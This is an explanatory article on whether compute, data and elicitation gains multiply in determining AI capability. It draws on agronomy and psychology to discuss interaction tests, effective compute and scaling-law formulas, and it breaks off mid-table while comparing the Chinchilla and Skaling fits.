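# Do the factors behind AI capability and risk multiply? Compute, data, elicitation and their interactions

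## What does it mean to say that capability factors multiply?

A multiplicative model of AI capability treats the performance of an AI system as a product of separate factors: the amount of computation used to train it, the quality of its algorithms and data, and the methods people use to get good work out of the finished system. Each factor changes the result by a ratio that doesn't depend on the other factors. If better data makes a small system twice as good, it makes a large one twice as good too. The model appeals to forecasters because they can estimate each factor separately and then multiply the estimates. Risk analysts also multiply factors, such as the number of people who might attempt some harm, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage follows.

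"The factors multiply" can mean that each factor rescales the final performance, or that the factors multiply together into a single input, which then determines performance through a further curve. A forecaster can hold either view without the other, and the two lead to very different predictions when performance is near a ceiling.

### The quantities involved

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and training is the process that sets them. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. For a standard language model, this total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens,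 so a developer with ten times the compute can train a bigger model, use more text, or do some of both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on very fast AI progress, cites estimates of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for the language model GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for its successor GPT-4, roughly a 10,000-fold increase.

Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. As compute grows, loss falls towards a floor that no amount of training can lower. The part above the floor is called the reducible loss. More parameters or data can remove it, and it falls approximately as a power law.

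A power law has the form y = k × x^b. If b is 0.5, quadrupling x doubles y, whether x starts at ten or ten billion. On logarithmic axes, the relation is a straight line with slope b. Economists call this slope an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one-percent change in one input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the elasticity of a power function is constant. For most other curves, it varies along the curve.

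Elicitation means getting more performance from a model after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into five kinds: tools, such as a web browser; better prompts; "scaffolding" programs that organise the model's work, such as agents; schemes that generate many candidate answers and pick one; and better data for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run, but some of the methods can multiply the compute needed for each answer by a hundred or more.

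### Products, sums and scarcest inputs

For three inputs, the multiplicative model is

Y = Ymax × f1(x1) × f2(x2) × f3(x3)

Here Y is the result, Ymax is the best attainable result, and each function f turns the level of its input into a number between 0 and 1. An input in full supply has f = 1 and does not reduce the result, while an input with f = 0.5 halves it, whatever the levels of the other inputs.

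Plant scientists used this form decades before anyone applied something like it to language models. In 1976 the physiologist Paul Jarvis wanted to predict stomatal conductance, which is how readily water vapour escapes through the pores of a leaf. Too little was known about the cells around the pores to build a mechanistic model, as Buckley and Mott (2013) recount in *Modelling stomatal conductance in response to environmental factors*, so Jarvis fitted a separate curve for each of light, temperature, carbon dioxide, humidity and the leaf's water status, and multiplied the five. A later paper on crop water use, *Scaling Up Stomatal Conductance from Leaf to Canopy Using a Dual-Leaf Model*, gives the formula in the form above, as a maximum conductance multiplied by stress functions that each run from 0 to 1.

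Jarvis proposed multiplying the factors as the simplest hypothesis, one "without any synergistic interactions". Beerling (2015), in *Gas valves, forests and global change*, reproduces his example: if the light allows 80% of maximum conductance and the temperature also allows 80%, the leaf reaches 64%. On field data, the model explained 51% of the variation in Sitka spruce and 73% in Douglas fir. Jarvis called it descriptive rather than mechanistic, and wrote that further experiments would have to show whether the hypothesis was adequate. Buckley and Mott think the model survives in climate models largely because it is simple and modular. They also note that it needs a lot of data, because the curves must be fitted to measurements over a wide range of conditions, and that the fitted values often change as a leaf ages.

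Agronomy has an older formula that multiplies factors, named after Mitscherlich and Baule. The web page *Mitscherlich's Law* lists their papers of 1909 and 1918. *Integrating the production functions of Liebig, Michaelis–Menten, Mitscherlich and Liebscher* (Nijland, Schouls and Goudriaan, 2008) gives a version in which each nutrient has a factor of the form 1 − exp(−a × x), where a is a constant and x is the amount of the nutrient in the soil. Each extra unit of the nutrient closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the maximum.

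One alternative to multiplying the factors is adding them. If Y = g1(x1) + g2(x2), each input contributes the same amount whatever the level of the other, so a plant with no phosphorus would still grow on its nitrogen. Another alternative is the limiting-factor model, in which the scarcest input alone sets the result. Carl Sprengel proposed it in 1840, and Justus von Liebig made it famous as the law of the minimum. Nijland and colleagues work with a field that can produce at most 20 grams of dry matter per square metre per day, where each gram of plant needs 0.02 grams of nitrogen and 0.002 grams of phosphorus. If each square metre gets 0.4 grams of nitrogen a day, enough for the full 20 grams of growth, and 0.015 grams of phosphorus, enough for 7.5, it grows 7.5 grams. Doubling the phosphorus would double growth to 15 grams, but doubling the nitrogen would have no effect.

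To compare the three rules, take two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a best possible result of 100 (the sum gives both inputs equal weight):

| Levels of the two inputs | Sum | Product | Scarcest input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the product column, raising the first input from 0.5 to 1 doubles the result for any nonzero second input. But this adds 25 points when the second input is 0.5 and 50 points when it is 1. The factors therefore interact (one factor's effect depends on the level of another) when we measure the effect in points, but not when we measure it as a ratio. A claim that two factors do or don't interact is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. With the sum, the gain in points is constant and the ratio changes.

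Agronomists have not agreed on which rule is best. *The Return of von Liebig's "Law of the Minimum"* compared the rules on corn grown with varying nitrogen and phosphorus and on cotton grown with varying nitrogen and water, and the scarcest-input rule fit the data better than the Mitscherlich–Baule product. Nijland and colleagues think an intermediate form suits most real situations best. One such form adds reciprocals: 1/Y = 1/Ymax + 1/(a × x1) + 1/(b × x2), with a and b constants. Its curve bends smoothly where Liebig's has a sharp corner, but an abundant input still can't make up for a scarce one.

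Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic for AI training. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the total compute. Making one of them ten times more efficient cuts the total from 1 to 0.55, an overall gain of about 1.8. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the overall gain would be only 2. A forecast that multiplied in the full tenfold gain would therefore greatly overstate the improvement.

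### Multiplying outputs and multiplying inputs

In Jarvis's model the outputs multiply, meaning that each factor rescales the final result. AI forecasters usually mean the other claim, which depends on a particular way of measuring improvements.

Better algorithms might raise the score on one test by a few points and slightly lower the loss on another, and these gains can't be added together. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every improvement into a quantity of compute. They estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match a model trained with the improvement and compute C. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. If an improved model does as well as an ordinary one with five times the training compute, the CEG is 5.

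Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm moves the whole curve to the left, because each level of capability now takes less compute. The gain is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves. Effective compute uses only this distance, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates the vertical distance, which is how much capability rises at a fixed amount of compute.

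The second claim is therefore

capability = F(compute × algorithm gain × elicitation gain)

where F can be any rising curve. The inputs multiply, and F does the rest.

When F is a power law, the two claims coincide. If F(z) = k × z^b, then F(compute × algorithm gain × elicitation gain) equals k × compute^b × algorithm gain^b × elicitation gain^b, so a given proportional change in any factor multiplies performance by a fixed ratio. With b = 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies performance by 3.16, a threefold algorithm gain by 1.73, and a twofold elicitation gain by 1.41. Together they multiply it by 7.75, the square root of 60. Power laws are the only continuous rising curves for which F(g × z)/F(z) doesn't depend on z for any gain g, which means that each gain has the same proportional effect everywhere.

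Benchmarks have ceilings, and nobody scores above 100%. Take a made-up test on which the score is 100 × z/(10 + z), with effective compute z set to 1 at the start. The first score is 9.1%. Now apply the same three improvements, and compare what each does to the score when it arrives first with what it does when the other two are already in place:

| Improvement | Score multiplies by, if first | Score multiplies by, if last |
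| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times the compute | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold algorithm gain | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2-fold elicitation gain | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The true final score is 85.7%, but a forecaster who measured each improvement alone and multiplied the three ratios would predict 233%. The inputs do multiply exactly, by construction, so doubling effective compute through elicitation has the same effect as doubling it with more hardware at every point on the curve. The forecast is too high because the elasticity of the score falls from 0.91 at the start to 0.14 at the end. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts of runaway progress, noting that if capability has a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without capability accelerating.

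Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Then a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, an algorithm that triples effective compute adds 4.8, and elicitation that doubles it adds 3, in any order. The gains add even though the factors multiply, so additive gains on such a benchmark are not evidence against effective compute.

A result can also be a product of separate factors without depending only on the product of the inputs. Suppose the result, as a share of its maximum, is the product of two saturating factors, x1/(1 + x1) and x2/(1 + x2). Two inputs of 2 give 44%, while inputs of 100 and 0.04 give under 4%, although both pairs multiply to 4. No single "effective input" can therefore replace the pair. Effective compute, however, treats its ingredients as perfect substitutes, so a laboratory whose algorithms are three times less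 efficient can catch up with three times the compute. If the factors each had their own ceiling, as in Jarvis's leaf, a weak one would cap the result no matter how much the laboratory increased the others. When both inputs are scarce, the result does depend almost entirely on their product, because each saturating factor is then nearly proportional to its input. Nijland and colleagues note the same of the Mitscherlich product.

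### A ledger in orders of magnitude

People who forecast with effective compute often count in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, because multiplication then becomes addition. For the three improvements above the ledger is:

| Improvement | Multiple | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10 | 1.00 |
| Algorithm | 3 | 0.48 |
| Elicitation | 2 | 0.30 |
| Effective compute | 60 | 1.78 |

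A run of 10^26 FLOP, up from 10^25, would be equivalent to 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, which is 60 times the earlier run's effective compute. How much more capable the model becomes depends entirely on F, and the gain need not be 60-fold.

The forecaster who multiplies 10 × 3 × 2 to get 60 assumes that each gain is the same at every scale. The 3 for the algorithm probably comes from an experiment at a different scale, perhaps with much less compute, and the forecaster uses it unchanged. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) drops this assumption by making the gain a function of compute, f(C), so that the new algorithm needs only C/f(C) to match the old algorithm at C. The usual single multiplier is the value of f at one reference scale. If the gain were 3 at the smaller scale and 6 at the larger one, the forecast should be 10 × 6 × 2 = 120. Epoch AI's graph represents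 a constant gain as two parallel curves, and Epoch AI's own explanation describes the picture as oversimplified for this reason.

The forecaster has also assumed that the gains stack in full. But an algorithm and an elicitation method might fix the same weakness, for instance if a new training recipe teaches a model to reason in steps and the prompt then asks it to do the same. If the twofold elicitation gain shrank to 1.2 with the new recipe, the total would be 36. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues calculated each method's gain at the scale of the experiment that introduced it. They warned that gains from scaling and elicitation might compound in complicated ways, and said it was unclear how much the methods could provide in combination.

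A CEG also applies to only one benchmark and one family of models. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many more. Anyone who treats elicitation as a single factor has to pick one number from this range.

### Who uses the form

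Much of the work on AI forecasting uses the concept of effective compute. In its summary of the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI uses it to report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), applies this form to the next decade. It multiplies three annual growth rates: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainties in the rates compound too. The first two rates multiply by definition, because operations per dollar times dollars gives operations. Including the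 third is valid only if a threefold gain in efficiency is always equivalent to three times as much hardware. The report also leaves open whether F makes capability grow in proportion to effective compute or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes elicitation as another factor. It puts growth in effective compute from the main training run at more than tenfold a year, and at more than thirtyfold when improvements after training are included. For the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, it multiplies the 10,000-fold growth in physical compute by about 80 for better algorithms, then adds elicitation to reach a total closer to ten million. This implies that elicitation contributed a factor of about 12, or slightly more than one of the seven orders of magnitude.

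Quantitative risk models also multiply their factors, but the product is expected damage itself, with no curve F applied to it. The factors are the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Doubling the total number of attempts doubles expected damage if the chance of success and the damage per success don't change.

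## How can one test whether factors multiply?

The simplest test takes four measurements: the result with neither of two improvements, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose the improvements are a new training algorithm and a better prompt. Call the result Y00 with neither, Y10 with the algorithm alone, Y01 with the prompt alone, and Y11 with both. If each improvement multiplies the result by a fixed ratio, then

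Y11 × Y00 / (Y10 × Y01) = 1

If each improvement adds a fixed amount instead, then

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 0

If Y00, Y10, Y01 and Y11 are 10, 20, 15 and 30, the product test gives 1, because the algorithm doubles the result with or without the prompt. The sum test gives 5, because the algorithm adds 10 points without the prompt and 15 with it. If Y11 were 25 instead, the sum test would give 0 and the product test 0.83. When higher results are better, a ratio below 1 means the two improvements together achieve less than the product of their separate gains, perhaps because both fix the same weakness.

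The test needs precise data because it combines the errors of all four measurements. If each measurement has an independent error of 3%, the ratio has an error of about 6%, so an apparent overlap of 5% could be noise.

Developers can vary compute and data by any amount, so the test also has a continuous version. The mixed derivative ∂²Y/∂x1∂x2 measures how the slope of Y along one input changes as the other input grows. It is zero everywhere if and only if Y is a sum, f(x1) + g(x2). Logarithms turn products into sums, so Y is a product of positive factors if and only if the mixed derivative of ln Y is zero everywhere. The two-by-two sum test adds up the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the four measurements. Positive and negative regions can cancel, so one set of four measurements can pass even when Y is not a sum.

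*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixed derivative of a language model's loss from a grid of training runs with different numbers of parameters and tokens. Around each point of the grid, it fits a small curved surface to the nearest runs, giving closer runs more weight. The coefficient on the product of the two inputs gives the mixed derivative. The estimate is sensitive to noise and to the number of neighbouring runs in the fit. It is still useful because the mixed derivative was non-zero across the grid, even though the slopes along each input looked nearly separable on their own.

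Researchers can also fit two formulas, one with an interaction and one without. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) does this for the mixture of training data, the share of text from each source. In its additive formula, the mixture has its own term, so its mixed derivative with model size is zero and the best mixture is the same at every scale. In its joint formula, the mixture also changes the terms for model size and tokens, so the best mixture depends on compute. The joint formula contains the additive one as a special case, so if fitted properly it always fits the original runs at least as well, and only new runs can show which formula predicts better. On GitHub code, the joint formula had the smaller error on the original runs (0.54% against 0.65%) but the larger error on bigger models not used in the fit (2.51% against 1.17%).

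### The verdict depends on the scale

Suppose a benchmark score follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (log10 C − 25)))

where C is effective compute. At C = 10^24 the score is 12%. A tenfold increase in training compute raises it to 50%, and so does an elicitation method with a tenfold compute-equivalent gain. With both, C is 10^26 and the score is 88%. Each improvement multiplied the score by 4.2, and the product of the ratios predicts 210%, as impossible as the earlier forecast of 233%.

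Converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), gives −2, 0, 0 and +2. Each improvement adds 2, so there is no interaction on this scale.

On this benchmark, even the direction of the interaction in percentage points depends on where the experiment starts. The table applies the same two tenfold improvements from three starting points:

| Starting compute | Neither | Either one | Both | Product test (1 if no interaction) | Sum test in points (0 if none) | Sum test in log-odds (0 if none) |
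| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 0.63 | +28 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 0.63 | −28 | 0 |

An experimenter who starts at 10^23 would conclude that compute and elicitation reinforce each other, and one who starts at 10^25 would conclude that they get in each other's way. Both would be describing the shape of the benchmark. (The zero in the middle row is an accident of starting and finishing equally far from 50%.)

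Psychologists faced this problem long before language models were benchmarked. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a correct response is interesting only as evidence about some underlying quantity, so the researcher has to specify how the two are related. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) borrows his example of driving 100 km. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time even with no ceiling or floor nearby, so avoiding extreme scores doesn't solve the whole problem.

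The right scale depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how many more support tickets a system will resolve should count tickets, and an interaction on that scale is a real feature of the outcome. Someone who wants to test effective compute should use a series of ordinary training runs to convert all four results into compute, then apply the product test to those amounts. On the benchmark above, the amounts are 10^24, 10^25, 10^25 and 10^26, and the ratio is 1. If a new training recipe cut the gain from elicitation from 2 to 1.2, as in the earlier ledger, the ratio would be 0.6. However, the ordinary runs have to reach the score of the model with both improvements, and that may be the only one of the four scores that is too expensive to match.

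### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

A rising transformation can stretch or squeeze parts of a scale, but it keeps the results in the same order. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some rising transformation makes the effects add. For example, suppose a system scores 10 with neither improvement, 20 with the first, 15 with the second and 90 with both. This looks like strong synergy, but relabeling the scores 0, 2, 1 and 3 keeps their order, and the sum test then gives 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. Such a relabeling exists for any four results in which each improvement helps both with and without the other. A two-by-two experiment can therefore reject a product on a scale chosen beforehand, but results like these can't show that the factors are inseparable on every scale.

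The exception is a reversal of rank. Suppose method A scores 40 with little compute and 60 with a lot, while method B scores 35 and 70. If the effects of method and compute added on some scale, the better method at one level of compute would be the better method at every level. Here A wins at the low level and B at the high one, and no transformation that keeps the order can change that. (Reversals between training datasets, which come up later, are interactions of this kind.)

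It's easy to miss a reversal on a graph, because the lines may cross only when a particular factor is on the horizontal axis. With compute on that axis, the lines for A and B cross. With the method on it, the line for low compute falls from 40 to 35 and the line for high compute rises from 60 to 70, and they don't cross. Wagenmakers and colleagues draw every type of interaction both ways, and one of the types that no rescaling can remove has lines that cross in only one of its two graphs.

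Garcia Marques (2014) gives the related rule that the smallest of the two main effects and the interaction in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable. In the example, the scores at high compute total 55 points more than those at low compute, method B's scores total 5 points more than A's, and the interaction is 15. B's advantage is therefore (5 + 15)/2 = 10 at high compute and (5 − 15)/2 = −5 at low compute. The signs differ because the interaction is larger than B's overall advantage. Rescaling the scores therefore can't remove the interaction, but it could change which method is better on average. For example, compressing the top of the scale so that 70 became 63 would give A the higher average.

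Many researchers don't realise that rescaling the outcome can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues asked 100 psychology students and academics to interpret invented experiments, and only four recognised the removable interaction as removable. In one journal's 2008 volume, only four of 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions were of the kind that no rescaling can remove.

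In many of the rest, one factor appeared to have no effect at one level of the other, so the lines touched without crossing. No rescaling can remove such an interaction either if the two results at that level are exactly equal, but failing to find a difference doesn't establish that they are. A benchmark that is far too hard for a small model easily produces this pattern, because the small model scores near zero with or without a better prompt, while the large one improves with it.

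### Testing separability with three levels

With at least three levels of each factor, an experiment can reject separability on every scale even when no ranks reverse. The method comes from conjoint measurement, a theory that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. It uses only the order of the results. Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, sets out their axioms, of which the important one here is cancellation (now usually called double cancellation). Let a, f and b be levels of one factor and p, x and q levels of the other, and let ≥ mean "gives at least as good a result as". Then:

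if (a, x) ≥ (f, q) and (f, p) ≥ (b, x), then (a, p) ≥ (b, q)

The condition follows from adding two inequalities. If the result depends on u(compute) + v(elicitation), the premises are u(a) + v(x) ≥ u(f) + v(q) and u(f) + v(p) ≥ u(b) + v(x). In their sum, u(f) and v(x) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving u(a) + v(p) ≥ u(b) + v(q).

Here is a made-up set of benchmark scores that violates it:

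| Training compute | Plain question (p) | Better prompt (x) | Agent software (q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 (b) | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| 10^25 (f) | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| 10^26 (a) | 45 | 65 | 80 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column from top to bottom, so there are no reversals, and the interaction in any two-by-two block, taken alone, would look removable by rescaling. But because 65 is higher than 60 and 25 is higher than 20, the condition requires the bottom-left score (45) to be at least as high as the top-right score (55). It is lower, so no rescaling of the scores can turn this table into a sum. The first tenfold increase in compute raised the score more than the better prompt did, and the second raised it more than moving from the prompt to agent software, yet the two increases together raised it less than the two steps in elicitation.

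No rescaling can turn it into a product either. Narens and Luce (1986) point out in *Measurement* that the additive and multiplicative versions are equivalent, because taking logarithms converts the multiplicative version into the additive one. The order of the results can therefore show whether two factors are separable, but not whether they "really" add or multiply.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because Luce and Tukey's theorem also assumes that each factor has enough levels to match any change in the other and that neither has infinitely large steps. No finite table can establish either assumption. The condition also applies only to exact comparisons, so when scores differ by only a point or two, the experimenter has to repeat the runs before counting a violation.

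### Effective compute claims more than separability

If compute and elicitation are separable, the result depends only on u(compute) + v(elicitation) for some functions u and v. Under the theorem, the data determine the shape of u. Effective compute requires assuming in advance that u is the logarithm of compute, because only then is an improvement in elicitation equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every level of compute.

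The stronger claim holds in an example from physics. Narens and Luce consider objects ordered by mass, which depends on volume and density. The ordering alone would fit volume squared times density squared just as well as volume times density. A further law about combining volumes ties the scale to ordinary litres. If one litre of some liquid has the same mass as three litres of another, then two litres of the first have the same mass as six of the second. The corresponding law for effective compute is that if an improved model trained with compute C matches an ordinary model trained with 3C, then an improved model trained with 2C matches an ordinary one trained with 6C. Separability doesn't guarantee this, so only experiments can show whether it is true.

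The additive formula for data mixtures shows how the two claims come apart. In that formula, a better mixture lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale. Say the amount is 0.1, and suppose the part of the loss that compute can remove is 0.8 at 10^22 FLOP and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute (the numbers are invented). To match the better mixture, a developer with the old mixture has to buy a further 0.1 with compute alone:

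| Training compute | Loss that compute can still remove | Level needed to match the better mixture | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| 10^26 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10^28 | 0.1 | 0 | no amount of compute is enough |

The mixed derivative of the loss is zero, so the better mixture lowers the loss by the same amount at every level of compute, and the two loss curves never cross. Effective compute with a constant multiplier is still wrong, and a forecaster who measured the gain at 10^22 and used it at 10^26 would be off by a factor of about 40. Showing that the compute-equivalent gain varies with compute is enough to refute the constant multiplier, even without a rank reversal or any interaction in the loss.

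### Three practical traps

Benchmark ceilings and floors can create interactions even after a sensible transformation. Suppose the benchmark from the earlier example becomes a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The scores of 12%, 50%, 50% and 88% become 34%, 62.5%, 62.5% and 91%. Their log-odds no longer add, and the sum test gives 0.63 instead of 0. Subtracting the guessing score and rescaling the remainder before taking log-odds corrects this. If wrong answer keys cap the best possible score at 95%, the ceiling needs the same correction. Near either end, small errors in score become large errors in log-odds, so it's much better to pick tasks on which all four scores fall well inside the range.

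When the outcome is loss, the natural test of whether improvements multiply uses the reducible loss, which is the total loss minus an estimated irreducible floor. Suppose the true floor is 1.5 and two improvements each halve the reducible loss. The total loss is then 2.5 with neither improvement, 2.0 with either one alone and 1.75 with both. To test for multiplication, the experimenter multiplies the reducible losses with neither and with both, then divides by the product of the two single-improvement losses, also measured above the floor. With the correct floor this ratio is 1. With a floor of 1.6 it falls to 0.84, which looks like synergy because the combined loss is lower than multiplication predicts. With a floor of 1.4 it rises to 1.07, which looks like overlap. Errors in the floor matter more as models approach it, because the remaining reducible loss becomes a small difference between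 two large numbers.

The sum test on raw loss doesn't have this problem, since a constant floor cancels out. But it tests for something different, and researchers who want to extrapolate have to estimate the floor anyway. Videau and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same training runs and estimated a floor of 0.45 without an interaction and 0.03 with one. They don't believe the loss would really fall almost to zero. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so a higher floor could explain much of the same curvature as a stronger interaction.

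The last trap is tuning, the choice of training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. The best settings change with the size of the model, the data and the algorithm. If an experimenter tunes everything for the baseline and reuses the settings in the other three cells, the ratio can be too low or too high, and it is hard to guess which. For two factors that multiply perfectly, if poor tuning lowers the result by 5% for each improvement alone and by 20% for the combination, the ratio will be 0.89 instead of 1. If it lowers all three results by 10%, the ratio will be 1.11. Videau and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size for every combination of model size and data, and they warn that poor tuning could hide an interaction or shift the apparent best balance between model size and data. They think differences in tuning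 partly explain why the interaction looks stronger in some collections of training runs than in others. Elicitation has the same problem, since a prompt that someone spent a week refining on the old model isn't a fair test of prompting on the new one.

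## Do model size and the amount of training data act separately?

Model size and training data multiply to determine training compute, which is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers have trained hundreds of models to find out whether the two also multiply in their effect on the finished model, and have proposed competing formulas for the loss, L.

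### Four formulas

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), that loss follows a power law in N when data is plentiful and a power law in D when the model is large enough. They joined the two in a single formula, which *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) writes as

L = ((Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D)^αD

The constants Nc and Dc set the scale of each input, and αN and αD are the exponents of the two separate power laws. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and L is (Nc/N)^αN. With an infinitely large model, the first term vanishes and L is (Dc/D)^αD. Between these limits, the outer exponent applies to the sum of the two terms, so the value of extra data depends on the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that data should grow in proportion to N^0.74, so a model eight times as large should have about 4.7 times as much text.

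Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used a plain sum in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from training runs. This formula is called the Chinchilla law, after the model in that paper. Under this law, replacing a small model with a large one lowers the loss by the same amount whether the models train on a billion tokens or a trillion.

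The two papers also gave different advice on how to divide compute between model size (N) and training data (D). Kaplan and colleagues recommended that N grow as compute to the power 0.73 and D as compute to the power 0.27, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times larger, but the amount of text would grow only 1.9 times. The Chinchilla law led to the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. Videau and colleagues report that later researchers traced the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters and tuned their runs, rather than to the change of formula. Those researchers did not revise the law's additive form.

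A pure product would be

L = E + A/(N^α × D^β)

This is the multiplicative model applied to reducible loss, and it can't hold for all values of N and D. If N is fixed at a thousand parameters and D grows without limit, the last term goes to zero, so the model would reach the irreducible loss and predict text as well as any model could. A thousand parameters can't hold enough knowledge of language to do that. The formula also implies that a model with enough parameters would reach the irreducible loss after training on a single page.

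The product formula also implies a strange way to split a compute budget. If the budget fixes N × D, the reducible loss is proportional to N^(β−α). When α is larger than β, it is always better to train a bigger model on less text, down to almost no text, and when β is larger, the reverse is true. Only the sum and the coupled formulas have a best balance between these extremes.

The fourth formula is the one Videau and colleagues proposed in August 2026 under the name Skaling:

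L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

A more general formula adds one parameter, k, to the Chinchilla law. It reduces to the Chinchilla sum when k is 1, and to Kaplan's formula, with k in place of αD, when β is 1 and E is 0.

### What k measures

The meaning of k is clearest if we hold the two one-factor curves fixed. Let a be the reducible loss of a model with N parameters and unlimited data. The data term is then zero, so a = (A/N^α)^k, and therefore A/N^α = a^(1/k). Let b be the reducible loss of an unlimited model with D tokens, so that B/D^β = b^(1/k). Putting both into the Skaling formula gives

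reducible loss = (a^(1/k) + b^(1/k))^k

At k = 1, this equals a + b. As k approaches 0, the exponent 1/k becomes very large and the larger term dominates the sum, so the result approaches the larger of a and b. This is the limiting-factor model, since the scarcer input contributes more of the loss.

If a and b are both 0.10, the sum gives 0.20 and the limiting-factor model gives 0.10. With k = 0.41, which Videau and colleagues estimated on the larger of their two main datasets, the result is 0.133.

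Now suppose a developer improves the model enough to halve a, and then the data enough to halve b. The last row shows a product that starts from 0.133, with each improvement halving the reducible loss:

| Rule | Start | One improvement | Both improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum (k = 1) | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| Coupled (k = 0.41) | 0.133 | 0.107 | 0.066 |
| Scarcest input (k near 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
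| Product | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.033 |

With the sum, each improvement reduces the loss by 0.05. With the coupled formula, the first reduces it by 0.026 and the second by 0.041, because the larger model can make better use of the extra data. With the product, the second improvement reduces the loss by only half as much as the first.

So "coupled" does not mean "multiplicative". On the scale of loss, the formula depends only on the scarcest input when k is 0, becomes a sum when k is 1, and approaches a product as k goes to infinity. Lowering k below 1 therefore moves the formula further from a product. Reaching the product limit also requires A and B to change along with k, because in a product each one-factor curve falls all the way to zero.

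Rescaling can also remove this interaction. Raising the reducible loss to the power 1/k turns the Skaling formula back into a sum, as taking logarithms does for a product. N and D are therefore separable on some scale in each of the formulas above, but the scale differs between formulas, and this matters for predicting the loss itself.

### What the training runs show

Videau and colleagues at Meta used two main grids of training runs. Houyi Li and colleagues published the first, Farseer, in 2025. It has 404 combinations of model size and data, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The second, Meta's own, has 134 combinations (an appendix counts 125), from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens.

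The non-zero mixed derivative described earlier comes from the Farseer grid. It was mostly negative, so raising N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. A product would make the derivative positive. Farseer's fitted exponents imply that the interaction, measured per doubling of each input, shrinks by only about 7% each time N or D doubles.

Adding a product term, G/(N^μ × D^ν), is not a good fix for the Chinchilla law. A positive G gives the mixed derivative the wrong sign. A negative G gives it the right sign, but the formula then predicts that a large enough model with little data gets worse as it grows. The Skaling formula avoids this problem because its loss always falls as N or D rises, whatever the value of k.

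Videau and colleagues then fitted the sum and the Skaling formula to part of each grid and predicted the remaining runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss:

| Runs to predict | Farseer, sum | Farseer, Skaling | Meta's grid, sum | Meta's grid, Skaling |
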